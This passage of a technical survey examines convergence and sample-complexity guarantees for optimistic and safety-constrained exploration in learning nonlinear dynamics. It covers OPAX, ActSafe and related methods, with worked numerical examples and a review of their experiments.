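When a learner must also stay safe, the domain it samples from changes as it learns. In the free-sampling proof the domain is fixed, so the largest variance can never rise. Suppose a safe learner has brought the variance below 0.01 throughout its certified region, and this certifies a new strip where the variance is 0.8. The largest variance in its domain then jumps from below 0.01 to 0.8. One way to save the proof is to restart the sample count after each expansion and limit the number of expansions. There can be no more expansions than grid points, which is why the number of grid points appears in the sample bound. The jump doesn't harm the learner, since it only means there is more room to explore.

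A more serious problem is that the learner may never find out whether an action is safe. Berkenkamp illustrates this with three policies. The first appears to offer the highest reward but is unsafe, which the learner doesn't know. The second is safe and earns little, but provides a little information about the first. The third is the best safe policy. A learner that seeks the high reward may keep running the second policy forever, because in a noisy system each run still provides some information about the first.

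The cart with a limit at 1.0 shows how little there can be left to learn. A risky push has a predicted position of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and with a multiplier of 2 the learner must reduce this to 0.075 to certify the push. The only related push it may safely try is half a length-scale away. With the same kernel and noise as in the earlier cart example, one sample of that push lowers the standard deviation of the risky push to 0.098, and endless repetition lowers it only to 0.094. If the prediction stays at 0.85, the upper bound never falls below 1.03, so the learner can neither certify the risky push nor rule it out. The 101st sample still gives about 0.000004 nats about the risky push, so a learner that continues while there is something to learn would keep sampling.

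A safe learner has to detect when it cannot settle a question safely. Berkenkamp writes that discrete algorithms can identify and avoid such questions. In continuous spaces they are hard to identify, and a policy may be safe by so small a margin that confirming it would take arbitrary precision. Setting a tolerance solves the practical problem but excludes actions that are only just safe.

Pursuing reward under a strict safety test leads to the opposite mistake. In another of Berkenkamp's examples, the best policy is safe but not yet certified, and a single run of a policy with very low reward would certify it. A learner that always takes the best certified policy never makes that run, so it never finds the best policy overall. An information-seeking learner would make the run because its objective ignores reward. This supports using information as the objective, but it doesn't help with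 the question that can't be settled with safe data.

Finally, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* notes that the set of safe policies is in general disconnected, and that a learner can't discover parts of the set that it could find only by running possibly unsafe policies. Its guarantee therefore covers only policies connected by a continuous path of safe policies to one the learner has already certified.

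Suppose a cart approaches a gap in its track. At speeds up to 1 it stops in time, and at 3 or more it clears the gap, but at any speed in between it falls in. A learner that increases its speed gradually will never get from the slow runs to the fast ones. With the rough kernel exp(−|z − z′|), perfect knowledge of every speed up to 1 still leaves 98% of the original variance at speed 3. This obstacle would remain even with a perfect proof and unlimited data. Prior knowledge could help. If the learner knew the equations for the jump except for a few constants, and could learn those constants from the slow runs, it could certify the fast run without trying the speeds in between.

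## Convergence guarantees for optimistic exploration without safety constraints

Without safety constraints, the learner may send the cart at the gap in its track at any speed. But it still has to reach the states it samples along trajectories that depend on the unknown f, and it still has to learn f at infinitely many points. The first convergence guarantees were proved under the assumption that f has a finite number of unknown parameters, which removes the second difficulty.

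### Linear systems and known features

The simplest case is a linear system, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t). In *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020) study how fast a learner with limited input power can estimate A when B is known and the system is stable. The rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the long-run average of x·xᵀ. Unlike the determinant, this eigenvalue is large only if the state moves a lot in every direction.

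Let m be the largest value of this eigenvalue that any allowed input can produce. To estimate A to within ε with probability 1 − δ, when both are small, any reliable method needs at least

λ² ln(1/(2.4δ)) / (8ε²m)

samples. With λ² = 0.1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and m = 1, that is 265 samples. The best input depends on A, so their algorithm alternates between estimating and designing. It starts with 100 steps of random inputs, fits A, designs a periodic input for the fitted system, applies it for three times as long, and fits again. As δ goes to zero, it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

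Random inputs would also identify A, but more slowly. If all d eigenvalues of a symmetric A equal 1 − 1/d and the input is much stronger than the noise, even the best Gaussian random input needs about d times as many samples as the designed input.

Random inputs can fail almost completely to explore a nonlinear system. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, give an example in which the state halves at every step before the learner adds a push of length at most 1. The dynamics change once the state is more than 1.5 from the origin. A learner that keeps pushing in one direction crosses that boundary at the third step, but the chance that successive random pushes line up falls exponentially with the dimension of the state.

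They study systems of the form f(z) = Aφ(z), where the learner knows the features φ but not the matrix A, and they use a single run without resets. Their algorithm finds the direction in feature space that the data cover least, uses the current estimate of A to plan a path to a state-input pair whose features point that way, follows the path with feedback, and fits A again. If the learner comes across an informative sample on the way, it takes it and makes a new plan. After n samples, the error in A is at most about

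(noise / controllability) · √(number of features · T / n)

Here T is the planning horizon, and controllability measures how strongly the learner can excite any chosen direction within T steps. The rest is the usual rate for linear regression. The factor T appears because each planned path may provide only one useful sample.

Because the parameter vector is finite-dimensional, a sample gives information about f wherever the same features are active, so the learner doesn't have to cover the state space. Model error can also take the system off its planned path only if the system passes through a state-input pair where the model is uncertain, which can happen only a limited number of times. Let M be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data, so that φᵀM⁻¹φ measures the uncertainty at a new sample. With three features and |φ| at most 1, this uncertainty can reach 0.1 or more at most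 261 times, however long the run is.

The assumptions are demanding. The learner must be able to excite every direction from every state, which rules out alcoves with no way out. It needs initial data good enough to follow its first plans. The disturbances must also stay below

controllability / (2L · (1 + g + … + g^(T−1)))

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the features and g is the factor by which a tracking error can grow in one step. For a pendulum with a time step of 0.05, g is at least 1.05. With T = 20 and the other constants equal to 1, the limit is 0.015. With g = 1.2 it is 0.0027. An unstable system can therefore satisfy the theorem only if it is almost free of noise, although Mania and colleagues note that this value of g is pessimistic for a pendulum, which can in fact follow a reference path.

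*Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) uses the same kind of model for a learner that has a task. In one example, a one-dimensional system has ten bumps in its dynamics, each active only within 0.1 of its centre, and a cost that is lowest when the state stays at the centre of the first bump. Random inputs almost never reach that bump. A learner that tries to estimate all twelve parameters equally well reaches it but spends most of its time on the other nine bumps. Neither approach found a good controller, but the paper's algorithm did, because it weights the uncertainty in each parameter by how much an error in that parameter would add to the cost.

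After N episodes, the controller's extra loss falls as 1/N. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than constant factors. The exploration routine also works for other design criteria, including the D-criterion, and for arbitrary dynamics, provided the relevant features are known. It needs a second algorithm that can control the unknown system with low regret, meaning little more total loss than the best policy. For the feature model, the known algorithm of this kind relies on an idealised planner, so the experiments use approximations.

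### Optimism through an extra input

If the true f isn't a combination of the chosen features, these guarantees no longer apply. A GP with the squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, and for such models Sukhija and colleagues proved what they describe as the first convergence guarantee for a rich class of nonlinear systems. Their algorithm OPAX would ideally run the policy that maximises

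J_n(π) = E[Σ_t Σ_j ½ ln(1 + σ²_{n−1,j}(z_t)/λ²)]

where t runs over the steps of the episode, j over the state components, and the average is over trajectories of the true system. This is the fixed-model upper bound on information gain. The learner can't calculate the average because it doesn't know f. If it put the GP's mean in place of f, it could miss a route, as the robot did at the fork in the corridor.

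OPAX uses a device from Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*. The planner gets an extra input η with one number between −1 and 1 for each state component, and predicts

x̂(t+1) = μ_{n−1}(ẑ_t) + β_{n−1} σ_{n−1}(ẑ_t) η(x̂_t) + w(t)

Setting η = 0 gives the mean prediction, and η = ±1 gives an edge of the confidence band. The planner chooses π and η together to maximise the score. The learner then runs π on the real system, where η has no effect. Curi and colleagues call η a hallucinated control because the planner treats its own model error as something it can control.

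At the fork, whether the robot reached the chamber depended on an error of one standard deviation, or 0.01. With a confidence multiplier of 2, η can shift the predicted position by 0.02, so the planner can find a path into the chamber and will send the robot to try it.

Searching over every function that fits the data is intractable in general. Choosing η is an ordinary control problem with a few more inputs, so existing planners can handle it, and the model has to be calibrated only one step ahead. However, η can change from step to step, so the dynamics can too, as in SafeMPC's worst-case analysis. The learner may then plan a trajectory that no single f allows. The proof still holds, because it only requires the optimistic score to be at least as high as the best true score, but such plans can waste episodes.

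### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that each component of f has norm at most B in the kernel's function space. Then for every N, with probability at least 1 − δ,

max_π E[max_z Σ_j ½ σ²_{N,j}(z)] ≤ C · β_N · T^(3/2) · √(γ_N/N)

The inner maximum is over the points z on the trajectory, C is a constant, and γ_N here is the capacity of N whole trajectories, or NT observations. Even for the policy that would lead to the most uncertain places, the largest variance on its trajectories is small on average once N is large enough.

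The proof follows the one for free sampling and changes it where the learner can no longer pick its samples:

1. More data never raise a variance. The score that any fixed policy would get in episode N is therefore at most the average of the scores it would have got in episodes 1 to N.
2. In each of those episodes, the best policy for that episode would have scored at least as much. This takes the place of sampling the most uncertain point.
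3. The learner didn't run the best policy, because it didn't know f. A regret lemma bounds how much less its own policy scored.
4. The score of the learner's policy and the regret are both at most a constant times β_N·T times the sum of the model uncertainties σ along the path that the system really followed.
5. Over N episodes, those paths contain NT points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of NT standard deviations is at most √(NT) times the square root of the sum of the variances, and that sum is at most a constant times γ_N.
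6. Dividing by N gives a bound on the score, and the straight line under the logarithm turns it into a bound on the variance.

The regret lemma in step 3 is the new part. Write π* for the best policy in episode n and π_n for the one the learner runs. The lemma gives

J_n(π*) − J_n(π_n) ≤ Σ_t E[V(x′_{t+1}) − V(x_{t+1})]

For each state the system actually visits, x_{t+1} is the true next state and x′_{t+1} is the next state the optimistic model predicts. V is the score expected under the optimistic plan from the next state onward.

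The proof of the lemma starts from calibration, which means that the true f lies inside the confidence band, so some choice of η reproduces it exactly. The best optimistic score is therefore at least J_n(π*), and the regret is at most the difference between the optimistic and true scores of π_n. The proof bounds this difference by replacing the optimistic steps with true ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the total by one term of the sum.

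This solves the problem of wrong turns, which invalidated the proof for known routes. A plan can now fall short only if x′ and x differ somewhere on the real path, and the distance between them is at most (1 + √d)·β times the model uncertainty there, where d is the number of state components. A failed plan therefore takes the system somewhere the model was still uncertain.

This step also causes the slower rate. A single term of the score is at most σ²/(2λ²), so without regret the average would fall roughly as γ_N/N, as it does when the learner knows its routes. But regret is proportional to σ instead of σ², which introduces the square root. Since β_N grows as √γ_N, the variance bound becomes γ_N/√N. The table shows the consequences, ignoring logarithms.

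| Extra data to cut σ tenfold | Squared exponential kernel | Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2, three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling, or trajectories with known routes | 100 times | 1,600 times |
| OPAX | 10,000 times | 10¹⁶ times |

The bound is also impractical in absolute terms. With C = 1, a multiplier of 8.8, a capacity of 20 nats and a horizon of T = 20, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 only after about 1.2 billion episodes. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes by eight. The true dependence on the horizon may be steeper, because the learner updates its model only between episodes. By the earlier calculation, this can multiply the sum of variances in step 5 by as much as T/ln T, ignoring constants.

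Sukhija and colleagues also prove that the finished model is good enough to control the system. For any task with bounded costs, the learner picks the policy with the lowest cost under the worst dynamics in the confidence band. Its extra cost compared with the best policy is at most of order

β_N^(3/2) · T^(11/4) · (γ_N/N)^(1/4)

which behaves like γ_N/N^(1/4). For a Matérn kernel, this goes to zero only if ν is more than one and a half times the dimension of z, so a pendulum would need ν above 4.5. Doubling the horizon now takes about 2,000 times as many episodes.

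### Why Gaussian noise makes such a difference

Step 4 depends on how much the optimistic plan's remaining score V can change between two nearby next states. In an unstable system, V could change greatly because a tiny shift in the state may determine where the trajectory ends up.

Gaussian noise smooths this out. At the fork, the predicted and true positions differ by at most a few hundredths, while each transition adds a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.32. Two normal distributions with this spread whose centres are 0.02 apart overlap by 97.5%. Whatever V looks like, its average under one can differ from its average under the other by at most 2.5% of its range. The proof uses a lemma of this kind from *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020). (With that much noise, chance would take the robot into the chamber about half the time anyway. The fork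 is only a trap if the disturbances are much smaller than 0.01.)

The lemma bounds the difference by the ratio of the shift to the noise, so the bound is weak when the noise is small. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.001 increases this ratio by a factor of about 300 and the required number of episodes by a factor of about 100,000. Noise makes f harder to measure, but in this proof it also prevents small model errors from determining the trajectory.

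The second version of the theorem allows any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This includes a disturbance that is always either −0.1 or 0.1, and no disturbance at all. The distributions of the two next states may then not overlap, so the proof has to use Lipschitz continuity to bound how far two trajectories can drift apart in the optimistic model. That model contains the term βση and can therefore be much steeper than f. The distance between the trajectories can grow at each step by a factor proportional to β, so over T steps the bound contains a factor β_N^T in place of β_N.

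With a multiplier of 8.8 and a horizon of 20, β^T is about 8 × 10¹⁸. Offsetting this factor would take around 10³⁶ times as many episodes. The bound still goes to zero for the linear and squared exponential kernels, because any fixed power of a logarithm grows more slowly than √N. For Matérn kernels, Sukhija and colleagues prove convergence only with Gaussian noise.

The exponential factor is needed when noise is absent or takes only a few values, but probably not for non-Gaussian noise in general. For example, if the disturbance were uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, a shift of 0.02 would leave an overlap of 98%, and the Gaussian argument would work almost unchanged.

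### What the theorem covers

The guarantee covers only what policies can reach within T steps of the start.

Within the horizon, the theorem has a stronger-sounding conclusion, that σ_N(z) goes to zero with probability one at every reachable z as N grows. With Gaussian noise, every state is formally reachable. The published proof relies on the claim that a positive density at z implies that some trajectory passes through z with positive probability. This is false because a continuous distribution gives every individual point probability zero. The Lipschitz assumption on σ repairs the argument. If σ(z) stayed above some ε, σ would exceed ε/2 throughout a small ball around z, and trajectories enter that ball with positive probability.

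However, the rate is an average over trajectories, so it gives only a weak guarantee for places the system rarely visits. If even the best policy reaches a region in only one episode in a thousand, the bound has to be a thousand times smaller to guarantee the same variance there. At a rate of 1/√N, this takes a million times as many episodes. Convergence in the limit covers the whole space, but in any realistic experiment the guarantee is useful only where a policy can reliably take the system.

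The theorem also uses rates for γ_N that hold on a bounded domain, but it doesn't assume the domain is bounded, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Without a bounded domain, γ_N can grow too fast for the bound to shrink.

For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the norm bound closes most of this gap. A function with norm at most B never exceeds B·√k(z, z), which is at most B. The next state is f(z) plus noise, so every state component after the starting state stays within B plus the largest disturbance so far. With B = 2, λ² = 0.1 and two state components, a thousand 20-step episodes stay within 3.7 of the origin with probability at least 95%, and a million episodes stay within 4.1. If the inputs are also bounded, then with high probability the states and inputs stay in a region that hardly grows with the number of episodes. This bound is much tighter than the general one for unstable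 systems, which grows exponentially with the horizon. But B must be at least as large as the largest value f takes, and the argument doesn't apply to a linear kernel, whose functions are unbounded.

The proof also assumes that the planner finds the best π and η, which nobody can guarantee for a nonlinear system. As with free sampling, it would be enough for the planner to always achieve at least half the maximum. The proof would fail if the planner overlooked an isolated region.

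Some practical shortcuts are likely to do that. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes an implementation of Curi and colleagues' method that draws random values of η at each step and keeps the one whose next state has the highest immediate reward. At the fork, both turns lead to next states with equally low reward, so this rule wouldn't prefer the turn to the chamber. Random draws also become less effective as the number of state components grows. The chance that every component of η has the right sign and at least half its maximum magnitude is 1 in 16 for two components and about one in a million for ten.

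### The experiments

Sukhija and colleagues tested OPAX in simulation on systems with between 2 and 58 state components. They used ten random seeds for each experiment, except on the largest system, where they used three. The comparison methods included random inputs and two planners that maximised the same score without optimism. One planner used the model's mean prediction, and the other sampled trajectories from the model.

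The first experiment measured the largest remaining uncertainty over the states a pendulum can reach. Random inputs reduced it more slowly than any of the active methods. The active methods all did well with a GP. OPAX ended with slightly lower uncertainty than the others when the model was an ensemble of neural networks.

The next experiments used the learned models for tasks such as swinging up the pendulum, driving a car out of a valley and making a simulated cheetah run. Models learned by active exploration did much better than those learned from random inputs, which never solved the car task. OPAX also matched H-UCRL, the reward-seeking method of Curi and colleagues, on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. On new tasks, such as running backwards when H-UCRL had trained to run forwards, the active methods did far better.

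The 58-component system was a seven-joint robot arm with four blocks. After exploring, the robot had to pick up and place blocks, throw them, and flip them. On all three tasks, OPAX did at least as well as every competing method, including CEE-US, an earlier algorithm for active exploration.

These results support exploring for information but only weakly support optimism, since the mean planner did almost as well as the optimistic one. One likely reason is that an information score already steers the planner towards uncertain states, so it rarely needs optimism to reach them.

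Optimism made a bigger difference when the planner maximised reward. On a pendulum with a small reward region and a penalty for using the motor, Curi and colleagues found that planners which averaged over their uncertainty left the rod hanging, because swinging it up was certain to incur the penalty and unlikely to earn the reward. The optimistic planner swung it up reliably. A fair test of optimism for learning dynamics would need a system with a hidden route, like the fork, but none of the tasks seems to have been designed with one.

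The experiments also only partly match the theorem's setting. Most of them used ensembles, which aren't calibrated in general, and all used planners that aren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Later work and faster rates

Recent papers address related questions. Caron and colleagues' convergence result concerns the reward, not which states an agent reaches. Arbelaiz and colleagues assume that their features can represent the true dynamics exactly, and they provide a planning method and a numerical study but no convergence guarantee. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) studies the fundamental limits of active learning in linear systems.

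A faster rate for GPs would have to come from a smaller multiplier β_N or a smaller regret term. Hu and Simchi-Levi's counterexample shows that the multiplier can't shrink for every kernel, although it might for the kernels people use. The regret term looks more promising. For dynamics with finitely many features, Mania and colleagues' method needs only 100 times as much data for a tenfold smaller error, while the OPAX bound requires about 10,000 times as many episodes for a tenfold smaller σ. Their learner starts with a model good enough to follow its plans, and it can excite any direction from any state. The OPAX rate may therefore be slower because its learner has to discover how to reach informative states while it learns the dynamics. If so, a learner that already had a rough but reliable model could avoid much of the slowdown.

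## Exploration guarantees under safety constraints

A safe learner has to begin with a rough but reliable model, because without one it couldn't certify that even its first run is safe. Safety also limits what it can learn, since some parts of the dynamics only appear when the system violates a constraint. Any convergence theorem for such a learner must therefore define full exploration to exclude those parts.

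### What full exploration can mean

Berkenkamp and colleagues define full exploration by comparison with an oracle. Their learner must bring a deterministic system to rest at a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, while keeping the system inside a region of attraction. This is a set of states from which the system, under the current policy, converges to the target without ever leaving the set.

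To certify such a region, the learner applies the grid check described earlier to a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target. At every grid state x in the region, the data must guarantee that

highest possible v(next state) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and L_Δ is a Lipschitz constant for the change in v. If v and the policy have Lipschitz constants of 1 and f has one of 1.2, then L_Δ is 3.4. With τ = 0.005, v has to fall by more than 0.017 at every step. Close to the target, v is smaller than 0.017, so no state there can meet this condition and the learner has to rely on its initial policy.

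The oracle starts from the same safe set but knows the effect of every certified state-input pair on v to within ε. It also knows the Lipschitz constants and the best policy. By the theorem, after a finite number of samples, the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have certified every pair that this oracle could certify, and only pairs that an oracle with ε = 0 could certify.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies whole policies as safe. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a budget d. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.05, a safe policy has a collision in at most 5% of episodes. The learner starts with a set of policies it knows to be safe and repeatedly expands this set by adding similar ones. Exploration is complete when the learner can find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best it could reach in a given number of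 expansions if it knew the dynamics to precision ε.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, also certify policies, which they call controls and describe with a few parameters. Their learner stops when its uncertainty is below a threshold η for every certified control. They do not analyse the size of the certified set, so a learner whose set hardly grew would also meet this stopping condition.

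The safety condition requires the system to be inside the safe region at each moment with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This is weaker than requiring a 90% chance of staying inside for the whole run. If a different tenth of the runs is outside the region at each of ten moments, the condition can still hold even though every run leaves the region at some point.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues require the system to stay within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Exploration is complete when the learner has certified every policy that keeps the true system at least ε inside its limits and leaves it in the safe set. As explained earlier, this requirement covers only policies connected to a certified one.

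In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) describe the endpoint of safe exploration as an equilibrium. A better model certifies a larger zone of state-input pairs, and data from that zone improve the model. At the equilibrium, the zone is the largest that the model can certify, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow. They prove that alternating between expanding the zone and refining the model reaches this equilibrium. Finding the most precise model is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm approximates it.

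| Result | Condition for safety | Exploration is complete when | Where the next run starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | The system stays in a region of attraction | The learner has certified what the oracle could | Any certified state |
| As and colleagues | Expected cost stays within a budget | The learner can find a nearly optimal policy among those it could reach | After a reset |
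| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | A high probability of being inside the region at each moment | Uncertainty is below η for all certified controls | After a reset |
| Prajapat and colleagues | The system respects its limits at all times | The learner has certified all connected policies with margin ε | Where the last run ended |
| Yang and colleagues | The system respects its limits at all times | Zone and model can't improve each other any further | Any state |

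### Getting to the next sample

The last column of the table shows how each result addresses the problem that invalidated the free-sampling proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues leave it unsolved, since their theorem assumes that the learner can reach the most uncertain certified pair. As a practical substitute, they suggest exploring by any method and switching to the certified policy at the boundary of the region. This keeps the system safe, but the learner may never reach the most uncertain pair.

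Brogat-Motte and colleagues restore free sampling by having the learner choose a control and a time instead of a state-input pair. After a reset, the learner can run any certified control, so it can sample any certified combination of control and time, and the free-sampling argument applies. In their experiment, two angles describe a control, so the learner searches only three coordinates, including time.

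The drawback is a narrower model, which predicts how the state is distributed under each control when the system starts in the usual way. It can't make predictions for a new starting state or a different type of control. The learner must also run each chosen control many times to estimate that distribution, and every run must end in a state from which the system can be reset.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, keeps the states and uses optimism, as OPAX does. In each episode, it searches over the certified policies and all plausible dynamics for the pair with the highest expected sum of model uncertainties along the trajectory. The system resets after each episode. ActSafe tests safety under the worst plausible dynamics and scores exploration under the best.

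To enlarge the certified set, the theoretical version bounds how much the expected cost could rise when the learner switches to a similar policy. If the inputs differ by at most s everywhere, the rise is at most

T · (L_c + T · C · L_f / λ) · s

where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, C is the highest cost per step, and λ is the standard deviation of the noise. With T = 20, λ = 0.32 and the other constants equal to 1, changing the input by 0.01 could raise the cost by about 13, out of a maximum of 20. A learner with 0.5 of its budget to spare can therefore change its inputs by at most 0.0004 in one expansion.

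The practical version drops these small steps and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the budget. A policy far from all earlier ones can pass this test, so the resulting set is not in general a subset of the theoretical one, although As et al. describe it as one. A distant policy that passes is still safe if the model is calibrated, because the test then covers the true dynamics.

### A run that is informative even when it misses

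Prajapat and colleagues study a single continuing run, so their learner cannot choose its starting state or rely on a reset. As in SafeMPC, its plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under all dynamics consistent with the data. Among the policies that meet these requirements, the learner looks for one that leads to an informative state-input pair under at least one plausible version of the dynamics.

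A pair counts as informative if the width of its confidence band, w = 2β_nσ_n, is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) · (ε_c + noise bound)

Here ε_c is the smallest width the learner is meant to find on the real path. The noise bound is the largest possible disturbance, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system together with its policy, and L_w limits how fast the width can change between states.

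As noted earlier, the run is informative whether or not the system reaches the planned pair. The proof makes this precise by contradiction:

1. Suppose the width was below ε_c at every pair the system visited.
2. Then the model's error was below ε_c at every step. By the earlier bound on compounding errors, the system stayed within (1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) · (ε_c + noise bound) of the planned path.
3. The width at the planned pair was therefore less than ε_c plus L_w times that distance, which is ε_d. But the learner chose the pair because its width was at least ε_d.

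Suppose there are no disturbances, L is 1, L_w is 0.1, the horizon is 20 and ε_c is 0.01. The system can then stray from the planned trajectory by at most 0.2, and ε_d is 0.03. If the planned width is at least 0.03, the sample will have a width of at least 0.01, wherever the system ends up.

Step 2 requires the optimistic dynamics to be as smooth as the true ones, which the confidence band alone doesn't ensure. The full proof therefore uses L + L_w in place of L, and the threshold in the example rises to 0.067.

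As with OPAX, the robot in the corridor can therefore take a wrong turn only if it passes through a place where it still has something to learn.

### From informative runs to full exploration

Each run provides at least one sample with a width of ε_c or more. As in the free-sampling proof, the information capacity limits the sum of all squared widths, so the number of runs n must satisfy

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ 8T / (ε_c² ln(1 + T/λ²))

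where γ_n is the capacity of n whole runs. (The paper writes β_n for the square of the multiplier.) If β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n, this inequality eventually fails, so the learner must run out of informative plans and stop.

It remains to show that the learner has then certified all the policies it should have. Suppose it has missed one that keeps the required margin. A path of safe policies connects this policy to a certified one, and that path must cross the edge of the certified set. A policy on the path just outside the edge behaves almost like its certified neighbour, so the model is accurate along its trajectory too, and all plausible dynamics predict nearly the same trajectory. At least one of these predictions keeps a margin from the limits, so all of them stay within the limits, and the learner would have certified the policy.

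The proof assumes a safe set like SafeMPC's, which may grow but never shrinks. For any plausible dynamics, it must also be possible to steer the system between any two states in the safe set within a fixed number of steps. The learner then doesn't need resets to avoid getting stuck, because every plan ends in the safe set, and from there it can reach the start of any other plan. A robot arm moving slowly near its rest position might satisfy this condition, but a chemical reactor that can't reverse a reaction would not.

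Learning every safe policy is wasteful if there is only one task. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward possible under the most favourable plausible dynamics with a reward that a certified policy is sure to earn, and stops when the gap is small enough. Until then, it looks for plans that meet the threshold and serve the task, and it replans as soon as it has an informative sample, without first returning to the safe set.

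If the dynamics inside the safe set are also already known to within ε_c, SageDynX stops after at most the same number of iterations. The reward of its final policy is then within a constant times ε of the reward of the best connected safe policy that keeps the margin. This bound applies only to finite-horizon rewards, although the safety guarantee holds at all times.

### How conservative the bounds are

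The threshold rule has a better rate than OPAX. With the squared exponential kernel, reducing ε_c tenfold takes about 100 times as many runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, while reducing σ tenfold under the OPAX bound takes 10,000 times as many. With a Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2 and three coordinates, the threshold rule's factor is 10⁸, the same as for a free-sampling learner that adapts to its readings.

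However, the margin ε can be very large. Even with unlimited data, it has to cover the effect of disturbances, and the proof's bound on that effect grows with the horizon. Suppose L is 1, L_w is 0.1, the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and disturbances never exceed 0.001. The margin is at least 1.5 for a horizon of 20 steps and 14 for a horizon of 31. Prajapat and colleagues' pendulum experiment has the same disturbance bound and a horizon of 31, but the pendulum's angle can vary by only 3.3 radians. With these constants, no policy would keep the required margin, so the theorem would give no exploration guarantee.

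Feedback makes a big difference. If it lowers L to 0.8, the smallest possible margin at 31 steps falls from 14 to 0.06. The number of runs is still far too large. For a margin of 0.1, a multiplier of 8.8 and a capacity of 20 nats, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁰ runs, or more than 900 years at the pendulum's time step of 0.015 seconds. (L_w = 0.1 is also favourable. For a squared exponential kernel with variance and length-scale 1, the width can change by as much as 2β_n per length-scale. A good physics model helps here, because it leaves a smaller unknown part.)

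The bound for ActSafe avoids the exponential dependence on the horizon by assuming Gaussian noise. The number of episodes n has to satisfy

n / (γ_n β_n⁴) ≥ constant · (number of expansions + 1) · T⁶ / ε²

so doubling the horizon multiplies the right-hand side by 64. Take two state components, costs and rewards of at most 1 per step, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and ten expansions. With T = 20 and the same multiplier and capacity as above, finding a policy within 1 of the best total reward takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Ten expansions also achieve little when each can change the input by only 0.0004. For Matérn kernels, the bound is finite only if ν is larger than the number of coordinates, which excludes a pendulum with ν = 5/2.

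In the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, most of the runs come from repeating each control. With four state components, two control parameters and dynamics of smoothness 7, making η ten times smaller takes about 270 times as many controls and, with the repetitions included, about six million times as many runs.

How much of this is unavoidable? Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower bound on the samples that any algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. For the squared exponential kernel it grows as

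(λ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(m/2)

where m is the number of state components. Their upper bound has the same power of ε but a logarithm to the power 2m. With m = 2, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, these logarithmic factors are about 5 and 450. For Matérn kernels the gap is much larger. In three dimensions with ν = 5/2, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the lower bound by 1,600 and the upper bound by 10⁸.

The lower bound comes from a special case in which the next state depends only on the input, so the learner can sample f anywhere. It shows how hard f is to learn, but leaves out the added difficulty of steering a system to each sample point. The comparison also ignores constants, including factors that grow exponentially with the horizon. The claim that the method is close to optimal therefore applies only to its dependence on ε, not to the total number of samples.

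### What the experiments measured

The algorithms work with far less data than the theorems require, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment. Their learner started with a model that understated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, and it improved a neural-network policy without the pendulum ever falling over.

ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes with a GP model, then used the model to plan a swing-up. It incurred no safety cost while exploring. OPAX and a version of ActSafe that relied on the mean model both broke the constraints, so accounting for the worst plausible dynamics mattered for safety. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

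As and colleagues then used ensembles of neural networks to control simulated robots from camera images. These networks aren't calibrated at the start, so the learner first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it violated the constraints much less than the competing methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them. On three tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than a learner that sought only reward. These results support exploring for information under safety constraints, but only after a long unsafe phase, which many real machines couldn't survive.

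Brogat-Motte and colleagues' experiment shows how much a strict safety condition can restrict learning. A simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square, one area of which had strong random disturbances, and end each run near its starting point. The table gives the mean squared error, over 1,000 controls, of the safety probability predicted after 1,000 iterations.

| Required probability of being safe and ending in the reset region | Error |
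|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

The safe learners did worse than a constant guess of 50% for every control, which would give an error of at most 0.25. Their model predicts a probability near zero for controls unlike any they have tried. The large errors suggest that many of the controls they never certified were safe. The guarantee still held for the certified controls, but it means little when the certified set is small.

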